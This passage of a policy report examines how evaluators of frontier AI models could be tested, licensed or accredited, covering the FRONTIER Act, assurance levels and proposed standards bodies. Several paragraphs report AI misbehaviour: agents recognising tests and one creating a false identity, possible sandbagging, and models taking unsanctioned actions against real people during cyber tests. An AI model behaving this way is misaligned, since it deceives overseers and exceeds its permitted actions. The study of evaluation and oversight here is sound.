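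Seah and colleagues break down the results by model and setting, not by institute, so nobody can use them to calculate an E_n score for the British or Australian team. But the exercise shows how a proficiency test could go wrong. Suppose one laboratory tests Model E at the lowest temperature and gets 0.70. Based on the figures in the table, a laboratory that used the highest temperature would get about 0.43. If each result has an uncertainty of 0.08 and the organiser takes the first as the reference, the second laboratory's score is −0.27 / 0.113, or about −2.4. The second laboratory would fail badly even though both measured accurately.

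The organiser could fix the temperature, the tools and the number of attempts for every laboratory. Their results would then agree more closely, but only because the laboratories had no chance to show how well they can elicit a model's capabilities. A fair solution would be to hold two rounds. In one, every laboratory follows the same procedure, which shows who can run a test without mistakes. In the other, each laboratory tries to get the highest score it can within the same budget, and the organiser compares that score with the best confirmed result.

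In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives one shared set of results, including a score of 32% on the 41-task ExploitBench. The institutes acknowledge that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than those for other models because it rests on this one benchmark. Working together probably improved the assessment, but separate results would have shown how much the findings of two of the best-placed evaluators differ.

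### Moving targets, leaked tests and few laboratories

Frontier models improve faster than accreditation bodies usually revisit laboratories. In that July assessment, the most capable models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. By September, OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on the benchmark. When every laboratory gets 100%, the benchmark can no longer be used to tell which of them tests well. An organiser can keep a frozen open model for checking basic skill, but will need new and harder tasks every few months. Accreditation bodies can grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods without a fresh assessment each time, as long as it validates them.

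Tests also leak into models' training data. NIST's new programme deals with this by keeping its data in a closed environment, and a proficiency test could keep its tasks secret until the round is over. But outsiders can't judge whether secret tasks resemble the danger being tested. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute suggests that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold details that would help an attacker or contaminate later tests.

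A harder problem is that models may recognise a test. In the English-language fraud and leak tests, Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases for one agent and five for the other in which the agent seemed aware of being in a simulation. One agent created a false identity while advising that people use "such simulations responsibly". Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for signs that a preview of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. They found initial evidence that it would not, but warned that awareness of the test made it harder to judge whether their results were valid, and that a model might misbehave only when confident it would not be caught.

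Comparing laboratories' results won't expose a model that holds back in the same way everywhere, because all the laboratories will report the same low score and pass. Giving them a model with a planted limit would at least show which ones can detect that something is missing. Access to a model's written reasoning may also help, but even a government institute can't always get it. Souly and colleagues had the full reasoning for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

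Testers can also make the test more realistic, but this carries risks. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), UK AISI disclosed in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, and that it had changed its protocols as a result. An accreditation body would therefore have to check that a laboratory can contain a model as well as measure it.

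Very few organisations can do all this. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each institute did in the network's three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling results to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the cybersecurity strand used the American centre's version of Cybench. Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator must be able to run and repeat its own tests, keep doing so over time and publish its findings, a standard that taking part in a joint exercise is not enough to meet.

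Proficiency testing can work with few participants. Consensus values need many laboratories, but an organiser can score even a single laboratory against a planted or confirmed reference value. At least six members of the network ran models in the third exercise: Singapore, France and South Korea in one strand, and UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia in the other. That is enough to start, provided that the institute setting the reference value is not also scored. ISO/IEC 17025 could delay proficiency testing, because it requires comparisons only where suitable ones exist. Until somebody organises them, a laboratory could gain accreditation for AI tests without comparing its results with any other laboratory's.

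### An accurate result from the wrong test

Even if a laboratory overcomes all these problems, elicits the model's full capabilities and reports a score with a small, accurately stated uncertainty, the developer still has to decide whether the test represents the danger. Intercode and Cybench are both sets of "capture the flag" hacking tasks, yet Model E solved two-thirds of one and a tenth of the other. If a policy required safeguards at a score of 50%, the choice of benchmark would determine whether the model needed them, and an accredited laboratory could vouch for either score.

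UK AISI and CAISI ran a test closer to a real attack, using Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directs it and gives it access to the network. They drew no broader conclusion because the simulation has no active defenders, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms and contains a route that its designers deliberately built in.

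ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that its method suits the intended use. If the stated use is "to decide whether this model could break into a defended company network", the assessor has some grounds to ask what connects the score to real break-ins. A laboratory could look for that connection by having models attack real networks with the owners' permission, and checking whether the models that do well in the simulation also do well there. Nobody can run such a trial for biological weapons. A laboratory can measure whether a model helps volunteers with harmless experiments that need similar skills, but experts would still have to judge how far the results apply to making a weapon.

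## How would proposed laws license evaluators of frontier models?

If a finding about a dangerous model depends on expert judgement, a government may want a say in who makes that judgement, and could require evaluators to hold a licence. The most detailed plan for this is a bill that members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, but the idea is several years older.

### From regulatory markets to a federal bill

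Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed *regulatory markets* for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can deliver them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better methods, so officials would not have to invent them. Officials would still have to stop the regulators from competing by being lenient.

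Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a voluntary system in which private bodies, overseen by the government, would certify developers. A certified developer would get some protection from lawsuits when customers misused its models. Under SB 813, a similar California bill from the same year, the state's attorney general would designate the private bodies, and a developer could use its certification as a defence if sued over an injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year.

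Other states have also considered voluntary schemes. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes states building markets that companies can opt into for risks such as chatbots that encourage self-harm. It argues that catastrophic risks "are too consequential to leave optional".

That article supported a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have the director of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, license independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Seven weeks later, the two introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier AI provisions as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would instead have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce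 for AI Security, license IVOs. It would require the largest developers to be assessed, without giving them protection from lawsuits in return.

In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill after 23 July, when the House referred it to two committees. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September and hoped to add rules on containing models. On 16 September, Trahan, Obernolte and eight colleagues urged House leaders to take up AI legislation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The details below come from the bill as introduced and may change.

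### Which developers would need an IVO?

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and divides their developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The money thresholds apply to a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
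| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

A developer has to meet both the spending and the revenue thresholds to be in a tier. One that spent $15 billion on AI but earned only $2 billion would need the yearly audit but not an IVO, even if it had built the most capable model in the world. A developer with the same spending and almost no revenue would need neither. This is a strange result for a law about catastrophic risk, since a model's revenue is a poor indicator of whether it can help someone build a weapon. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them.

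### How an applicant would get a licence, and lose it

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, metrics and other methods it would use
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer takes it
- how it would keep its methods up to date
- any subcontractors
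- the technical qualifications of the people who would do the work

To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

Read literally, the second finding is almost impossible to make, because no set of methods can ensure that a model is acceptably safe. In practice, the Under Secretary would have to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. The bill also does not require anyone to watch applicants at work before licensing them, whereas accreditation bodies send assessors to watch certifiers. A firm with a good plan and poor staff could therefore get a licence, unless the rules add a trial assessment.

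The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified do not achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has not met its other obligations under the law.

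The fourth ground lets an IVO keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer was at fault for not carrying it out. The exception is fair, but it also gives IVOs a reason to list every weakness they can think of. If a report contains 60 recommendations, officials may have trouble telling which two are urgent.

### What an IVO would do

A very large developer must give its IVO timely access, on request, to the unredacted records, staff, systems and other information the IVO reasonably needs. The developer can impose narrowly tailored security measures, but the IVO must describe any important limits in its report. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier can let a client withhold test records and doesn't have to tell anyone who later relies on the certificate.

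The IVO would assess continuously rather than once a year, covering the developer's own use of its models as well as public releases. The table lists the main deadlines.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| IVO sends an assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer | At least every six months |
| Developer tells the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations | 14 days after it receives the report |
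| IVO gives its opinion on whether that response is adequate | 7 days later |
| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | 30 days after it receives the report |
| IVO sends a supplemental report if it decides that an earlier finding no longer holds | 7 days after its decision |
| IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours after its determination, at most |

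The government and the developer receive each report at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate the wording first. The supplemental reports matter because an episode like Astra's can begin and end well within six months. New capabilities are one of the bill's grounds for a supplemental report, but the seven days start only once the IVO has decided. The bill does not require a developer to alert its IVO as soon as a test gives a worrying result, so the IVO would have to keep asking.

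An IVO also depends on existing records and on staff who are willing to talk. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but they can't keep records that were never made, such as an explanation of why three attempts at each task were enough.

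Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had included protections for them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the bill, any member of the public can confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model. An employee's concern that a capability test was too weak is not such an incident, although an IVO would want to know about it.

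The bill would license evaluators rather than models, in that the IVO could not block a model and developers would not need its approval before a release. Large developers would have to file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, but nobody would test the model as part of this process. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day.

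It is harder to make a developer fix less urgent problems. If an IVO reports that a developer's tests for biological weapons are inadequate, but nothing suggests imminent danger, the developer must reply, publish a summary and file the IVO's opinion of the reply. It can be fined up to $1 million a day for missing any of these steps, but the bill does not directly penalise it for leaving the tests as they are. The Under Secretary must set rules for when corrective action is mandatory, and much of the IVO's influence would depend on how often it is.

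### The yearly audit that needs no licence

Large and very large developers would also need a yearly audit of whether they comply with their own published safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence but would need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

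The auditor would report whether the developer substantially complied with its framework, describe any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It could require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid copying them or taking notes.

This audit resembles certification under ISO/IEC 42001, because it also checks the developer against rules that the developer wrote. It improves on a certificate because it explicitly covers the safety framework, the auditor needs access to relevant experts, and the public can read some of the findings. A certification body could probably do the work if it hired the right people. But the hypothetical developer whose hacking test gave 38% would pass, because it followed its own procedure. The outside team's result of 57% would not count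 as a deviation from that procedure.

The bill gives unlicensed evaluators another possible role. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer uses a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed its thresholds. An organisation such as METR could carry out this assessment at the developer's invitation, although the bill does not specify how thorough it must be.

### Would an IVO have to judge a threshold determination?

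Under the bill, the developer sets its own risk thresholds and assesses whether each model has reached them. The IVO assesses whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and "mitigation of detected risks" are adequate. On a narrow reading, this means reviewing a system of rules. King's supportive article, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, reads the IVO's task this way, as judging whether a developer has a framework that is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk when followed properly.

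The words "detected risks" are a particular problem for a narrow reading. If weak elicitation hides a model's hacking ability, the developer has not detected the risk and so has nothing to mitigate. An IVO would have to catch the mistake under "risk monitoring" instead, by finding that the tests could not have revealed the ability.

Other clauses are about models. An IVO must make a referral if it determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It can also lose its licence because of problems with the models it verified, even if the developer's framework looked good. An IVO that examined only the framework would therefore risk losing its licence.

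The bill's central standard also seems to require some view of what a model can do. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is likely to bring benefits worth $50 billion, and the worst realistic cyberattack with its help would cost $10 trillion:

0.1% chance of the attack × $10 trillion = $10 billion, so the benefits are greater

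1% chance of the attack × $10 trillion = $100 billion, so the risk is greater

An IVO might choose the lower probability if it accepted the developer's score of 38%, and the higher one if it knew about the 57%. It needs an estimate of the model's abilities to apply the standard, but the bill doesn't specify whether the IVO must make that estimate itself.

Most plausibly, an IVO must judge whether the developer's method for reaching determinations is adequate, and may examine any particular determination. No clause requires it to reach its own conclusion on each determination or to run a capability test. The phrase "materials, records, personnel, systems" would probably give it enough access to run tests, but it could write a complete report without running any.

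This is still far more than a certification auditor can do. In the example, an IVO could say that three attempts per task are too few, even if the developer followed its procedure exactly. It could recommend a hundred attempts and better tools, then give an opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids auditors to recommend specific solutions.

A licence would mean that the government had found the IVO independent and its plan adequate. It would not show that any particular report was right. The bill leaves the minimum requirements for assessments to regulation, and the Under Secretary could use them to make reports easier to compare with later evidence. For example, the rules could require every report to state, for each threshold, whether the IVO agrees with the determination, whose tests it relied on and how much higher a score might go with more effort.

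### Why private evaluators?

Congress could instead pay a government institute to do the assessments, but the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), written for the June draft, argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Fathom, a non-profit that also supported SB 813, likes that the bill does not write a single testing method into law. It wants competing IVOs to improve their methods, and those whose work proves unreliable to lose their licences.

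Tests can become outdated quickly, which supports this argument. If a regulation had named ExploitBench as the official hacking test in July 2026, Astra's perfect score would have made it nearly useless by September, well within the 180 days the bill allows for writing rules.

The Washington Examiner article gives another reason for not simply funding CAISI to run the tests: "the tests don't exist yet". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly observes that the third-party audits in a separate federal blueprint from OpenAI would depend on methods nobody has developed. But if adequate tests don't exist, it is hard to see how an applicant could submit a plan that is adequate in every element.

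The Under Secretary would have two unattractive options. One is to refuse every application, but then the duty to hire an IVO would never begin, because it starts a year after the first suitable licence, or later for a developer that has only just become large enough. The other is to license applicants with promising but unproven methods. This seems better, provided that the office says openly that the methods are unproven and checks early reports closely.

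Even without such a delay, the system would start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of August. If the first IVO then got its licence on 1 March 2028, existing developers would have until 1 March 2029 to hire one, and the first report could arrive as late as September 2029, two and a half years after the law passed.

Meanwhile, the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and this bar has no delayed start date. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill overall, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That would be an easy change. Voluntary state schemes might survive under the current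 text, since they do not require anyone to take part.

Several endorsements in the same release come with reservations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but said it has flaws and would be hard to pass.

### Could the government tell a good plan from a bad one?

Private evaluators can design tests so that the government doesn't have to, but officials still need to recognise a good test. An official who knows little about elicitation might license a firm that proposes three attempts per task and reject a firm whose less familiar method works better.

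The text of the bill largely supports the claim in the title of one critique, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. The Under Secretary's post appears in the definitions, in a single sentence that has the Secretary of Commerce appoint someone to it. The bill provides no budget or staff for licensing, and the fees it charges large developers cover only the cost of their yearly disclosure statements. Even established programmes can run short of staff, as NIST's cryptographic testing programme did.

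One decent reply is that comparing five plans is easier than writing one, because an official can ask about the differences between them. If four applicants plan to give a model extra training before testing it and the fifth does not, the fifth should have to explain why. The expert panels could help with the comparison. Congress could also provide money separately, as it does for many agencies, though it would have to do so early enough for the agency to hire people before the first applications arrive.

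The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study the market every year. The office would count the licensed IVOs, assess whether they can meet demand, look for barriers to entry and evaluate how independent they are. But the bill doesn't ask it to check whether the IVOs' conclusions are right.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

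A developer would choose and hire its own IVO. Pollution auditors in Gujarat worked under the same arrangement and reported many false readings, even though the state certified them. An IVO would also have very few potential clients. If it had four that paid about the same, losing one would cost it a quarter of its income, which would give it a strong reason to keep its clients happy. The bill does not limit how often a developer can change IVOs or require the developer to explain why it dismissed one.

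The bill requires an IVO to be independent of the AI industry, but most of an IVO's income is likely to come from AI developers. The bill leaves the details of conflicts of interest and funding to regulation. It bans fees that depend on the result for the compliance auditor but not for IVOs, which may be an oversight. The regulations could extend the ban to IVOs and could also require developers to give the government their reasons before switching IVOs.

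Supporters can point to several features that make leniency riskier. The government sees each report in full, a named official at the IVO must certify that it is accurate, and the public sees a redacted version. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment. These features would probably deter crude favours, such as leaving a known failure out of a report. But developers would have a reason to hire an IVO that sincerely believes in undemanding tests, and the features would be less effective against it because its reports would be truthful.

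An IVO would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that acted consistently with its legal obligations and official guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

This is a much lower standard of care than French courts applied to TÜV Rheinland, which had missed the anomaly in PIP's gel purchases. An IVO that carelessly missed a similar anomaly would be immune.

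The best argument for immunity is that lawsuits would achieve little. An IVO with $20 million in assets that faced claims for $1 billion could pay only 2% of them, and the possibility of ruin might stop good evaluators from applying. Victims could still sue the developer, whom the immunity does not protect. As a compromise, Congress could make an IVO liable for negligence up to the limit of a compulsory insurance policy. Insurers would then have their own reason to check whether an IVO's tests are any good.

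The bill sets no fine for an IVO that breaks the rules, so revoking its license is almost the only way to hold it "accountable for real-world outcomes," as Fathom describes IVOs.

### Too few evaluators

A strict independence rule would exclude some of the best evaluators because they have worked for developers, while a loose one would do little to ensure independence. The smaller the pool of evaluators, the more likely an independent verification organization (IVO) is to ask its staff to assess former colleagues' work.

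An IVO could hire one organisation to test for biological weapons risks and another to test for cyberattack risks. This would let a small group of biologists take part without learning how to assess a company's governance. The IVO would remain responsible for the whole report, and the subcontractors would have to meet the same requirements on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. ISO/IEC 42006, by contrast, does not let a certifier outsource any part of an audit.

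It is less clear whether these subcontractors would share the IVO's immunity. Under the bill, a subcontractor stands "in the place of" the IVO and has the same obligations, but the immunity clause mentions only licensed IVOs. A careful lawyer might therefore advise a university laboratory against working as a subcontractor, so Congress should specify whether the immunity applies to subcontractors.

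The bill describes one licence for the entire assessment, and an applicant's plan has to cover everything from benchmarks to corrective action. A specialist could not apply for a licence in its own field alone, as firms in Singapore's tester programme can. This favours large consulting and accounting firms, which have lawyers, secure offices and experience of auditing big companies, and can hire the scientists later. A newcomer might have better tests but struggle to pay for the application before it has any clients.

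A lower standard would bring in more applicants, but some would be weak, and developers could choose the weak ones. Three good IVOs would probably be better than ten of mixed quality, though three would leave little spare capacity if one lost its licence.

### How soon would a bad evaluator lose its licence?

Revoking licenses works well when failures are common enough to show which evaluators are careless. A city can judge a restaurant inspector partly by how many people fall ill at restaurants the inspector passed. Catastrophes caused by AI models will hopefully be much rarer, so they would give a regulator less evidence about which evaluators are careless.

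Suppose an IVO has a 1% chance each year of approving a model that then causes a catastrophe. The probability that it goes ten years without one is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

So there is about a 90% chance that the Under Secretary sees no such failure in a decade. Now suppose another IVO is three times as likely to fail. Its chance of a clean decade is:

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

If officials initially thought it equally likely that an IVO was one kind or the other, ten clean years would raise the probability that it was the safer kind only from 50% to 55%:

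0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.74) ≈ 0.55

Watching more IVOs does not solve the problem. If five IVOs each have a 1% yearly risk of failure, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will fail within ten years. But a failure would mean the catastrophe had already happened, and it would provide little evidence about the other four. Even the IVO that failed may have been careful but unlucky.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its methods are obsolete, if it has seriously departed from its plan, or if the models it verified lack acceptable risk mitigation, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The outside team's score of 57% could be enough to start an investigation if the IVO had accepted the 38%.

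To find such mistakes, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Suppose a careless IVO reaches a wrong conclusion in one report out of ten, and a second team would notice half of those mistakes. Each check then has a 5% chance of exposing one. With two checks a year, the chance of exposing at least one mistake within ten years is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

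By comparison, a catastrophe would have had about a 26% chance of exposing the IVO with a 3% yearly risk in the same period. With four checks a year, the chance that the checks would expose it rises to 87%, but only if the second team uses its own approach to elicitation.

These checks are optional, however, and another IVO may be the only body able to do them. A competitor has a reason to look hard for mistakes, but it also has a reason to be lenient, because the IVO it checks this year may check it the next.

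The Under Secretary might also hesitate to act on what the checks find. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing American public companies in 2002, after the Enron scandal, and its clients had to find new auditors among the four large firms that remained. If only two IVOs had licences, revoking one licence would leave the other IVO to assess every very large developer, or leave some developers with no assessor. The law requires revocation once the Under Secretary makes the necessary finding, but an official who fears the consequences can delay making it.

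## What other ways of qualifying frontier evaluators have been proposed?

A government can try to raise the quality of evaluators without licensing them. Researchers have proposed a body that would accredit and inspect auditors, AI executives have proposed an industry-funded tester and a federal certification scheme, and the British government has leaned towards certifying individual professionals. Each plan needs someone to set the standard for evaluators and someone to check who meets it. For evaluators who assess capability thresholds, the check should also cover how well they judge evidence, such as whether they would notice that the hypothetical developer's 38% came from weak elicitation.

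### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start from a different question, how far outsiders should trust an audit's conclusion. Brundage works at AVERI, and the dozens of co-authors include staff of METR and Fathom. The paper calls for auditors to use non-public information to verify developers' claims and evaluate their systems and practices. It focuses on developers of models no more than a year behind the best.

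The paper grades audits on four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), based partly on how much access auditors have to the model. With black-box access, auditors send the model prompts and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also inspect its internal workings. Gray-box access lies in between.

| Level | Duration | Access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with some safety filters off, plus a few internal documents | The auditors' own tests, limited red teaming and interviews with key staff |
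| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use and of past decisions | Repeats of some of the developer's tests, extensive red teaming, checks for sandbagging, interviews across the company |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, and any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, and review of major decisions as the company makes them |
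| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware and the whole organisation | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections and physical tests of hardware |

At AAL-1, auditors accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment. An AAL-4 audit should remain reliable even if the developer is actively cheating, and Brundage and colleagues think governments may one day need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

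They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice. They counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage among the first audits to reach it, while most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year with some investment, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. METR's staff inside Anthropic have since gained some of the access AAL-2 requires, but an audit's level also depends on the tests and checks the auditors do.

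Suppose an AAL-1 team spends three weeks on the model that scored 38%. Audits at this level can miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation brings out, so the team might truthfully report that it found nothing to contradict the developer's score. An AAL-2 team that repeated the developer's test would also get about 38%, but it would then try harder attacks and look for hidden ability, which gives it a fair chance of finding the 57%.

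Even in a high-level audit, a weak team could spend a year with full access and still choose poor tests, so Brundage and colleagues also set requirements for the work itself. Auditors should choose their own metrics instead of just confirming the developer's, elicit the model's true capabilities, and check that tests resemble real use. Where possible, they should write down their questions and criteria before seeing any results. These requirements address the validity of a determination, which the rules for certifying management systems barely cover, but someone still has to check that auditors meet the requirements.

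### Who would audit the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the non-profit that has overseen auditors of American listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The new body would write standards, subject to final government approval. It would also inspect audits, and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and having it repeat the audit.

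Passing the necessary laws would take time. The paper proposes that, until then, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public reports on auditors' work, published at least every quarter. The reports would cover, for example, whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

One proposal is a separate accreditation programme for people and organisations. People would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity or capability evaluation. ISO would call this certification of persons. Organisations would qualify through their credentialed staff and their quality management systems. An endorsement in capability evaluation comes closer to the skill frontier evaluators need than anything in ISO/IEC 42006, but its value would depend on an examination that nobody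 has written yet.

Credentials like these could exclude small research groups, which may have a leading biologist but nobody to handle the paperwork. The programme partly avoids this by letting unaccredited people do technical work in limited roles, under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues especially want to recruit academics, including graduate students. A small group could therefore contribute, but it might have to work for a large professional firm, and the lead auditor would decide how much weight to give its findings.

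Standards could also lock in immature methods. The paper proposes keeping the goals general and letting the practices change. A rule that auditors must bring out a model's true capabilities would still apply after several generations of models, while a rule requiring a hundred attempts at each task might be outdated by the next. But general rules are harder to enforce. To discipline an auditor for accepting three attempts, an inspector would have to prove that three were too few for that model.

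Financial independence is a harder problem. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. A firm that audited all five for equal fees and had no other income would get 20% of its income from each. It would have to earn a quarter of its income elsewhere to bring each developer's share down to 15%, and half to bring it down to 10%.

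Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier auditing may need a higher limit, but they would prefer to stop developers from paying their auditors directly, and they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one alternative, a central organisation that would accredit and fund evaluators.

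### A standards body funded by industry

In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision.

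The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for cyber, biological and other dangerous abilities, and could look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests related to national security. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, so the body would in effect be licensing models.

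Hassabis proposes a body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need very good staff and a lot of computing power. He also suggests that it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough.

Under this plan, the standards body sets the requirements and does much of the evaluating itself. It could also encourage outside auditors to help with assessments and new benchmarks, but Hassabis sets no qualifications for them. He also doesn't explain who would decide when the tests were good enough to be compulsory. If the body made that decision itself, it would be judging its own tests, and the only check would be whatever problems its federal overseer noticed.

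That overseer would need to understand elicitation, and it would have no long record of past failures to guide it. A body with excellent engineers would probably choose better tests than most private evaluators do. But if it chose a weak test, every developer would pass that same test.

Hassabis deals with outdated methods more convincingly. The body he proposes would update its evaluations perhaps every quarter and drop benchmarks that models had mastered. ExploitBench showed that even quarterly updates might sometimes be too slow.

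Capture by industry is the more serious worry. The developers would provide most of the money and advise on the first tests. A company that helps write a test learns what is in it, and can train a model to do well on it without meaning to cheat. Hassabis expects the body to develop its own secret tests later, but until then it would have to rely on the companies it was testing to explain what makes a test hard.

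The proposal was popular with technology executives. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists endorsements from the heads of Microsoft, Block and Box, and reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". These executives may expect to influence the body, but they could equally be worried about the same risks. Their support doesn't show whether the tests would be any good.

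Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

### OpenAI's certified assessors

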